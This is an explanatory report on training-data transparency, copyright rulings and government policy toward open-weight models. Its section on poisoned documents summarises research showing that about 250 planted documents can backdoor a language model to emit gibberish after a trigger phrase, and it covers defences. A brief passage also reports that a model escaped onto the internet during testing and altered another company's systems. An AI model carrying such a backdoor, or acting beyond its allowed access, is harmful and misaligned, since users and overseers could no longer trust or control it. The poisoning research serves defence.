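At a minimum, a developer can describe its training data in a public document. Readers then know roughly where the data came from but have to trust the description. A developer can also let selected people inspect the data without letting them copy it. In 2024, OpenAI did this for lawyers representing authors who had sued it, requiring them to use a computer without an internet connection. Or a developer can release the data, so that anyone can search it, check the description against it or train another model on it.

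Suppose an illustrator wants to know whether a company trained its image generator on one of her drawings. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the kind of description California requires might give her a dataset's source and collection period, but it need not list individual works. An inspector could search for the drawing and tell her whether it was there. If the company released the data, she could look for herself, but everyone else who downloaded the files would also have the drawing.

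### What outsiders can find

Training data can reveal mistakes that nobody can see in the weights. The invented lender has repayment records only for the people it accepted, so its network never learned whether the people it refused would have repaid. An outsider who saw the data would soon notice that those people were missing. The lender would probably break privacy law if it published its customers' files, so letting outsiders inspect the data suits this case better than publishing it.

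Access to the data also helps people judge test scores. Suppose a model answers 670 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and a search finds 200 of the questions in its training data. The model got 190 of those right but only 480, or 60%, of the 800 it hadn't seen, so the published score of 67% exaggerates its ability. Testers who can't search the data have to guess which questions to discard, or write new ones and keep them private.

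Published training data also lets researchers study how a model learns facts. OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few capable language models whose developer publishes all the training data. In 2025 Jack Merullo and colleagues used it to study facts such as "the capital of France is Paris". For some kinds of fact, the network has one simple calculation that links the pairs of names. For example, it might turn the numbers that represent any country into the numbers that represent its capital. The researchers counted how often such pairs appeared together in OLMo's training text, and found that the network consistently had such a calculation when the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times or more, whether that happened early or late in training.

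The researchers could have found the calculation from the weights alone, but not what produced it. Their finding still explains only a small part of how one network stores facts, and they had to work it out themselves. Publishing the data did not reduce OLMo's inherent opacity, but it gave them something to test their explanation against.

People whose work may be in the data have a more immediate interest in seeing it published. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, advised the judges to set aside the questions about training in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. There was no evidence that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles, he said, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*. In the European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News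 Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026), the council's director asked how publishers could enforce their rights without the information needed to prove such use. The complaint is fair, because only Google could have checked. A court-appointed inspector could settle the point without giving the articles to anyone else.

### Abuse images in a public dataset

In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. Stability AI used part of it to train Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,000 links in it to suspected images of child sexual abuse, and child-protection organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after comparing the links with lists from these organisations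 and others like them and removing 2,236.

*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) cites this case as a reason for disclosure, because the public knows about the images only because outsiders could inspect the dataset. A closed developer that crawled the same websites might have the same images without anyone finding out. But for more than a year anyone could have used LAION's list to look for the images, and LAION couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded. LAION could have made the same comparison before the first release. Letting specialists inspect a dataset before it is published would keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the harm.

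Private material is harder to catch because no organisation keeps a list of it. In 2022 an artist searched LAION-5B and found photographs of her face that a doctor had taken for her medical file. If LAION removes the links to such photographs from the next version, the photographs remain in earlier copies and perhaps in models already trained on them.

LAION published links because distributing the images themselves would have raised copyright problems. EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. A Hamburg court accepted that assembling a dataset like LAION's can fall under this exception, and a higher court upheld the ruling in December 2025, as Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* reports. The exception allows copying for analysis but doesn't let a developer republish copyrighted works such as novels. A developer that wants to release all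 its training data has to use works that anyone may share. The French company Pleias does this with a collection of about two trillion tokens, but the developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, used about 15 trillion, mostly from the web.

Companies also treat their choice and cleaning of data as a trade secret. Two developers with the same architecture and computing power can end up with very different models because one has better data, so a rival would gain a lot from the files or from a detailed account of how they were chosen and cleaned. Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason not to release the data, but a weak reason not to describe it in general terms, since a rival would gain much less from learning that a company had crawled Reddit.

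### Biological data

A few datasets may be too dangerous to release even if nobody owns them and they contain nothing private. In February 2026, Jassi Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues proposed sorting biological data into five levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels, in the journal *Science*. Most data would stay open, and the tightest controls would apply to data that could teach a model how changes to a virus affect the way it spreads or evades immunity.

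Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA instead of text, shows why the timing of such controls matters. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, but outside researchers later restored some of the missing ability by fine-tuning it on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. They could do so because laboratories had been putting such genomes in public databases for decades.

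Restrictions can do little about data that is already public. They could matter more for new experiments, which may produce more measurements of dangerous traits in one year than laboratories had previously published. But vaccine researchers need those measurements too, and a small university without the right credentials would probably wait longest. Publishing a dataset, like publishing weights, can't be undone, while a government can lift a restriction later.

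### Poisoned documents

Keeping training data secret can also hide sabotage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, reports that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and added documents that taught them to write gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents worked about equally well at every size, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

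The experiments undermine the hope that a huge training set will dilute a few bad documents until they have no effect, but it's easy to read too much into them. A model with 13 billion weights is tiny next to Kimi K3.1 Pro, and writing gibberish is a simpler behaviour to plant than, say, hiding security flaws in otherwise good code. The attacker would also have to get the documents past a developer's filters.

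An attacker can tamper with training data without a public dataset, by putting text on a website and waiting for a developer's crawler to collect it. A published list of links makes this easier, since it identifies pages that people will download again. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that for $60 they could have bought enough expired web addresses to control about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller LAION dataset. A publisher can prevent this by including a digital fingerprint of every file, so that users notice if the content behind a link has changed.

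Public data also helps defenders, though less than one might hope. In a dataset of 260 million documents, 250 poisoned ones amount to about one in a million, so someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing one. Public data is more useful once a user notices that a model behaves strangely after a certain phrase. Anyone can then search the data for that phrase, and everyone who trains on the dataset can remove the poisoned documents. If the data is secret, only the developer can search it. Open data with fingerprints therefore probably helps defenders more than attackers, although neither group gains much from only a description of the data.

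### The EU's required summaries

Laws have so far mostly required developers to describe their training data rather than publish it. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, in which developers must, among other things, name the main public datasets and the websites from which they took the most material, and explain how they dealt with copyright owners' objections and illegal content. According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*, developers can say less about licensed data, and must publish the summary by the time the model reaches the EU market. Developers of models already on sale when the rule began have until August 2027.

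Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the form for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures. One range for text runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens, so a developer could use several thousand times as much data without changing its answer.

Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to request documents, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Five days later AIAL, a research group in Dublin that studies AI accountability, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that the summaries were hard to find and often hard to use. Most companies said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, but not which version, so nobody could look up which pages it included. No company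 listed the websites it had crawled itself, although the form asks for them.

AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries, along with 46 models that seem to need one but don't have it. OpenAI's gpt-oss is among the 46, even though anyone can download its weights. AIAL has graded 64 of the summaries, from A+ to F, on how much they disclose and how useful the disclosures are.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
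|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | C+ | C+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Anyone can download DeepSeek-V4 and Phi-4, but their developers disclosed less about the training data than OpenAI did for a closed model. Bria AI, which sells image generators, received two of only seven top marks for usefulness, so a business can evidently write a good data summary and stay in business. Bria has little to hide, though, because it trains on pictures it has licensed.

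*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out the method behind the grades. They measure what a summary contains, but they can't measure whether it is true, because outsiders have nothing to compare it with. An inspector from the AI Office would be much better placed to check.

Companies have a strong reason to be vague, because naming a doubtful source gives evidence to people who might sue them. Nor does naming a source make its use legal. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that a Munich court held this in July 2026. In August AIAL found that the summaries mentioned none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits. Better forms won't change that unless the expected fine is larger than the expected damages. But there are signs that pressure works.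 In early August AIAL could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, and its later list includes DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent.

### California's list and a federal bargain

California's AB 2013 has required a similar description since January 2026. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) lists the 12 topics that developers of generative AI must cover, including who owns the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted works or personal information. The law has no penalty of its own, so the state's attorney general would have to enforce it through a general law on unfair competition.

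Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the California law, arguing that it forced the company to speak, exposed its trade secrets and in effect took its property without payment. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He thought it was probably a valid rule about commercial speech because it helps customers choose between models. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that he left open whether training data can be a trade secret but found xAI's claim too general, since the company hadn't shown how its datasets differed from its rivals'. On 18 November xAI asked a federal appeals court to overturn his decision. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI.

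OpenAI and Anthropic had both published their descriptions without going to court. xAI has also published summaries in Europe, and AIAL gave the one for Grok 4.5 a C for usefulness, slightly better than OpenAI's grade. California's list seems unlikely to reveal secrets that the European one does not. xAI has a stronger argument that the law is unfair to developers that built their systems before it existed, because they may not have kept the required records.

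The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would encourage developers to disclose the sources of their training data without requiring them to. If a developer published documentation covering those sources, among other things, the bill would shield the developer from some lawsuits over errors its AI product made when used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. A patient whose doctor relied on a faulty model could therefore lose a claim against the developer, even if the patient had never read the documentation.

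### Do weights contain copies?

If a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on, sharing the weights means sharing those works, so keeping the training data secret doesn't settle the copyright question. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London seemed to reach opposite conclusions about whether weights contain such copies.

The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that GPT-4 and GPT-4o reproduced large parts of them almost exactly when simply asked for the lyrics. OpenAI replied that its models hold statistical patterns, not texts. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains that the court didn't require GEMA to show where in the network a song was stored. The court held that recognisable lyrics in the output were enough, because the match was too long and complex to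 be a coincidence, and that fixing a work as numerical probabilities still counts as copying it.

The exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI from GEMA's claim. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court applied the exception to assembling the training data but not to training the model. OpenAI had to stop storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. OpenAI has appealed to a higher court in Munich.

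In July 2026 the same Munich court ruled against Suno, an American music generator, over six well-known tunes. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also keeps a song in an altered and slightly incomplete form. But an MP3 player returns the song every time, while GEMA entered some of its prompts as many as 176 times, which weakens the comparison. The court answered that the prompts contained no melody or rhythm, so repeating them couldn't have supplied the tunes. That seems right about where the tunes came from, but it leaves open how rarely a model can reproduce a work and still count as containing a copy of it. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* reports that Suno intends to appeal.

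Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. It dropped its main claim because the training had taken place abroad, but argued that the model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into Britain. The judge disagreed, holding that the weights store none of the works and are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

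The two courts disagreed less than this suggests. Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion contained its photographs, as Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out. It argued that a model can count as an infringing copy because developers copied works to make it. The London judge therefore had no memorised pictures to consider, whereas the Munich judges did have memorised lyrics to consider. Both findings could be true of the same model, which might reproduce the lyrics of a famous song but retain nothing recognisable of a photograph that appeared once in its training data.

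Getty's argument would reach much further than GEMA's. If it succeeded, a model could be an infringing copy even if nobody could extract a work from it, which might cover almost every model trained on unlicensed material. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, calling the point novel and one on which reasonable lawyers may differ. Getty took the argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

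That appeal matters most to developers of open-weight models. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that the judge treated offering the weights for download in Britain as importing them, and found that Stability knew or should have known the relevant facts. Only her finding about copies protected the company. People who use a closed model through a website never receive the weights, so its developer has less reason to worry about import rules.

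GEMA's victories were both against closed models, but they could also affect published weights. OpenAI and Suno can retrain a model or move it to servers abroad. If an open-weight model could recite the same nine songs, every German university or hospital with a copy on its servers might be storing the lyrics illegally under the Munich court's reasoning, and the developer couldn't recall the copies.

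If the judges of the EU's highest court follow Advocate General Szpunar's advice to set the training questions aside, they won't yet decide whether a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it. Szpunar did say that the exception for text and data mining generally allows training, as long as the developer has lawful access and the owner hasn't opted out, according to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026).

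Developers can reduce the risk before the courts settle the matter. The Apertus team trained its model without having it learn to predict a small share of the tokens in each passage. A model trained this way tends to make mistakes when reproducing a long text, because it has to guess those tokens. The team also removed material from websites that had since opted out of crawling. This would help against a claim like GEMA's, which depends on getting the songs back out of the model, but would do little against Getty's, which depends on how the developer made the model.

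## How have governments treated open weights, and could a ban work?

In December 2026 developers could still legally publish model weights in the United States, the European Union and China. The EU had set conditions for the most powerful models, and officials in Washington and Beijing had discussed restrictions. An American ban would have to survive a free-speech challenge, and it would come too late for models people had already downloaded.

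### American policy up to 2025

In 2023 President Biden ordered a study of powerful models whose weights are widely available. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and internet policy, carried out the study and reported in July 2024. It compared restricting publication, monitoring the models while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* favoured monitoring. The government would collect evidence, evaluate it and act on the results, and could still restrict some classes of weights later.

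That advice fit the evidence in 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues rated the added danger from hacking as low. But by the time monitoring shows that a model is dangerous, people already have it.

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a government licence to send abroad the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted published weights. A company would have needed permission to copy its closed model to certain foreign data centres, but not to post the same weights online. *The Open Weight Paradox* compares this kind of control to guarding a factory after putting the blueprints on the internet.

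The exemption for published weights is reasonable if the aim is to protect trade secrets from foreign rivals, because a company that publishes its weights has given up the secret. But it defeats the purpose if the aim is to stop dangerous abilities from spreading.

The rule never had much effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and rescinded most of it, including the control on weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The document that rescinded it also tightened controls on the chips that Chinese companies need to train models. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will rent companies headquartered in China computing power above a threshold equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100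 chips.

In between, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models. It left each developer to decide whether to publish its models, and treated American open models as a way to spread American technology abroad.

### The bans Washington considered

While the official plan praised open models, some officials were working on ways to restrict Chinese ones. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which summarises reporting by Axios, says the Commerce Department drafted rules as early as summer 2025 to protect American supply chains from Chinese models. Advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked the drafts. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, officials returned to the idea and considered sanctions, security warnings, and an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American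 companies hosting Chinese models.

The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred banning particular models to a blanket ban. Officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers. The technology industry objected, most visibly in the July letter that Nvidia organised, and the administration backed off for the time being. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* reports that the administration decided to focus on making American models more competitive.

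On 4 August the White House told the leading American companies that its voluntary safety reviews would exclude open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Officials did not publish the framework, and in October Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered.

The White House hasn't explained the exemption either. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two likely reasons. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so reviewing those safeguards would mean little. The exemption might also encourage American companies to publish more models.

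MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea but thinks they need the same reviews as closed ones. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during security testing because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption, the government would review Meta's closed models, which Meta can withdraw, but not Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta couldn't withdraw after publishing the weights.

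MacCarthy's answer about safeguards is less convincing. He says people can remove them from closed models too, for instance by fine-tuning, but a closed model's developer controls who may fine-tune it and can cut off a customer. A better answer is that reviewers can test a version without safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

He also accepts that reviews would be ineffective unless the government could ban models that failed them. That raises the question of whether such a ban would be constitutional and enforceable.

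### What agencies may use

Congress has had more success restricting what the government itself uses. The defence law for 2026 bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek, from the investment firm behind it, or from other companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* notes that the defence secretary can grant exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. The ban also covers contractors, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

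Two proposals would go further. The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) would extend the restriction to the whole federal government and to any software built on a forbidden model, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Agencies would have to remove such software from existing systems, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would apply only to the Pentagon, but it names ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent.

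| Measure | Whose use it limits | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the 2026 defence law | The Pentagon and its contractors | In force |
| China FIREWALL Act | All federal agencies | Introduced on 1 October; not law |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill | The Pentagon | Not law; final bill still to come |
| Duty to disclose Chinese models publicly | Private companies | Under discussion in the administration |

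The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, but a vote to begin debate in the Senate had failed the week before, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. By 4 December negotiators had nearly finished combining the two versions, and Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that they might release the result within days. Her report covers new limits on chip sales but does not establish whether section 1651 will be in the final bill.

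Section 1651 also covers "derivative" models, meaning those made largely from a forbidden model. A contractor couldn't get around the rule by fine-tuning Kimi and renaming it, merging it with another model, or quantizing it (rounding the weights to save space). The definition includes distillation, so it may cover some American models. The Pentagon might still be able to use Thinking Machines' Inkling, whose training data came partly from Kimi K2.5, depending on how officials interpret the word "substantially" in the definition.

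Compliance would also be hard to check. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to the original's, so an inspector who has both sets can compare them. Distillation leaves no such trace in the weights, and an inspector may not see a closed product's weights at all, so the Pentagon would often have to rely on the contractor's own account.

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended similar bans in a report on Chinese models. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists proposals to keep the models out of federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and bar the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. The administration is considering a milder measure, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Companies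 such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, would have to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI.

Purchasing rules are easier to defend in court than a general ban, since the government is choosing its own suppliers. Two analysts quoted in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* recommended them for this reason, and also recommended that the government publish what it knows about the models' security risks. Purchasing rules can also affect the private sector, because a software company that sells to both government agencies and shops may not want to maintain two versions of its product. The rules protect the government from flaws in the models, but they don't stop criminals from using those models.

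### The EU's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers are exempt from the first two requirements if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. They must still follow a copyright policy and publish the summary.

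The exemption treats publication as a good substitute for documentation. That is partly right, since anyone with the weights can test the model. But documentation might show a hospital how the developer tested the model or where it tends to fail, which the weights themselves don't show.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training compute shows which side of the line a model is on:

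operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

- Apertus, the open Swiss model, has 70 billion weights in its larger version and learned from 15 trillion tokens. That makes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so it stays below the line and keeps the exemption.
- Llama 3.1 405B learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.8 × 10²⁵. It is well above the line.

Llama would fail on its licence too, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's separate permission.

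Developers of models above the threshold must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They don't need permission to publish them. If they release the weights, filters on their own servers do little to reduce the risks, so they have to rely mainly on changes to the model itself, such as filtering its training data.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A company that sells access can comply within hours, but one that has published the weights can do little beyond taking down its own download page.

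### China's talks with its developers

In early July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, both open and closed. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, noted in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that the limits might apply only to future models and might never come into force. He argued that China's regulators could already block open releases and evidently hadn't been worried enough to do so.

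Webster suggested watching for two signs. Companies that used to publish their best models might keep new ones closed, or new open models might come with limits the government required.

The big releases continued. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 about two weeks later, Z.ai published the stronger GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Alibaba was keeping its best model closed, but it had started doing so in the spring, apparently for business reasons. In the autumn, Moonshot and Tencent reduced their models' hacking ability. That would fit Webster's second sign, but the companies may also have wanted to avoid blame for an attack, so it is weak evidence of an official order. In late November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) still wrote only that Beijing had "reportedly considered" restricting access.

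Beijing has reason to hesitate. The same report quotes a Chinese government aim of building an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which China can't do if foreigners can't get its models. But a Chinese ban on publishing models would have a much larger effect than an American one, because Chinese companies produce nearly all of the up-to-date open language models.

### Are weights speech?

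The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that restrict freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which block speech before it is published. A ban on publishing weights would be a prior restraint if weights are speech.

The argument that model weights are speech goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. Export law required him to get the State Department's permission to publish it, and the department refused permission for both the source code and a paper explaining it. Bernstein sued and won. On appeal, a panel of judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel declined to say the same of object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs.

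The case set no binding precedent, because the appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and the government then settled. But other courts followed its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did.

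Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment doesn't generally protect weights as speech. Programmers read source code to learn each other's ideas, but nobody reads weights that way. Even an expert can't tell what weights mean without running the model or analysing it with a computer. He borrows an example from Orin Kerr, another law professor, that a padlock isn't speech even though handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to explain how it works.

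He allows for exceptions. If a ban on sharing weights kept people from using a model at all, it might violate their rights, as a ban on selling a video game would. Someone might also publish weights mainly to protest AI regulation.

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, takes the opposite view. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, makes an argument that runs roughly like this:

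1. A language model's weights are data, while separate algorithms do the calculating.
2. The data represent an enormous collection of human speech.
3. People chose what went into the collection and how much weight to give it, and the Supreme Court protects editorial choices of this kind.
4. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either, but the music on it is still speech.
5. A law against creating or sharing such weights therefore restricts speech itself.

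His fourth step is the weakest, because a language model mostly writes sentences that nobody wrote before, unlike a CD player, which plays back a recording. The comparison works better for memorised texts, such as the lyrics that GPT-4 repeated in the Munich case, but a ban wouldn't be aimed at those. The third step is stronger. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would differ from one trained on MSNBC, as Paradis points out, and a law that allowed one and banned the other would be censorship. But a law against models that can break into computer networks has nothing to do with viewpoint.

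The outcome of this dispute determines how strong the government's justification must be. Under strict scrutiny, which Paradis wants, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Under intermediate scrutiny, which courts apply when a law restricts speech only incidentally, the law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burden speech no more than necessary. Preventing attacks on hospitals would probably be a sufficient interest under either standard. It would be harder to show that a ban was narrow enough and would prevent those attacks. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* concluded that a California bill on models with hazardous capabilities would have passed the test.

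Rozenshtein argues that weights get no protection because they are inherently opaque. That argument would weaken if interpretability research let scientists read ideas out of a network. It is already a little weak for scientists. Researchers who published the circuits in GPT-2 could tell colleagues exactly which model to examine, and those colleagues needed the weights to check the claim. This looks rather like the exchange of ideas the judges protected in Bernstein's case.

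A Chinese company publishing from China can't claim First Amendment rights, but Americans who want to download its model perhaps can. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. In January 2025, however, the court relied on concerns about the data TikTok could collect when it upheld a law banning the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Those concerns would do little to justify banning a model that runs on an American server and sends nothing to China.

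EFF, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, revived his argument in June 2026, when the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. It argued that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old limits on encryption, but accepted that real security risks might justify some regulation if the rules were rational and applied equally.

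### A licence with safeguards for speech

No court has settled whether the First Amendment protects model weights, so lawmakers have to write rules without knowing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes building protections for speech into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights are speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think weights are probably unprotected, and that even if they were protected, a licensing system with proper procedures would probably be upheld.

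The Supreme Court described such procedures in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Applied to weights, with invented deadlines, they might look like this:

1. The law names the dangerous abilities, the tests for them and the results that count as failing.
2. A developer submits a model. The agency has 30 days to approve it or go to court.
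3. In court, the government has to prove that publication would be dangerous. The developer doesn't have to prove that it would be safe.
4. The judge decides within another 30 days, and the weights stay unpublished until then.

This reverses the burden of proof in Malgieri and Pasquale's licensing plan, under which a system is illegal until its provider justifies it. This would also have ruled out anything like the Fable letter, which cited no published test and took effect without a judge's approval.

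If a judge wrongly allowed a film, however, the state could still prosecute the cinema and stop the next showing, whereas a mistaken release of weights would be permanent, whether the judge erred or the agency missed its deadline. A legislature could give the agency more time for models that come close to failing, but the longer the delay, the more it would look like the censorship the court objected to.

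Congress would also have to pass a new law. Mark and Scher argue that courts would not let an agency claim such a large power under an old statute. They also doubt that ordinary rule-making is fast enough for AI, and slow rule-making would be a serious problem for a system that depends on up-to-date tests.

### Following a banned model

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model as large as Kimi K3, and two weeks later the US government finds that the model can break into hospital networks. A valid law bans the model, and officials try to enforce the ban.

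The US government can't give the developer orders, since it is in China, but it can punish it. The Commerce Department's Entity List is a blacklist of foreign companies that Americans may not supply with certain technology without a licence. In April 2026 a House bill proposed using that list, along with financial sanctions, against companies that distil American models, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. But Z.ai was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3, and the list doesn't stop Americans from downloading the model, because it only restricts what they can supply to the company.

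Financial sanctions are stronger, since they can forbid Americans to deal with a company at all. But the 1977 law behind most of them doesn't let the president block "informational materials" such as books and films, and it's unclear whether model weights would count. Judges relied partly on that exception when they stopped the first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020.

The next target is the websites that distribute the weights. Hugging Face, an American company, would have to delete its copy, but Chinese sites would not. People can also pass the files directly to one another, as they did with Meta's first Llama model. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second and fit on a portable drive. A website that blocks the exact files can miss a version with rounded weights, because rounding changes every file.

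A ban would work best against companies that run the models for others. According to the Manhattan Institute, Amazon, Microsoft and smaller hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks serve open models to American businesses. These hosts have too much to lose to ignore the law. Airbnb uses its Chinese models only through American hosts, so it would lose them when the ban took effect. The TikTok law took the same approach, threatening app stores and hosting companies with fines. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that scaring the big hosts away from Chinese models would push startups towards "sketchier providers".

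Cloud companies also rent out bare chips, and they don't normally check what customers run on them. A law could make them check, but a company that searches its customers' computers for forbidden weights can also see their patient records and business plans, which would undo much of the privacy that people wanted from open models.

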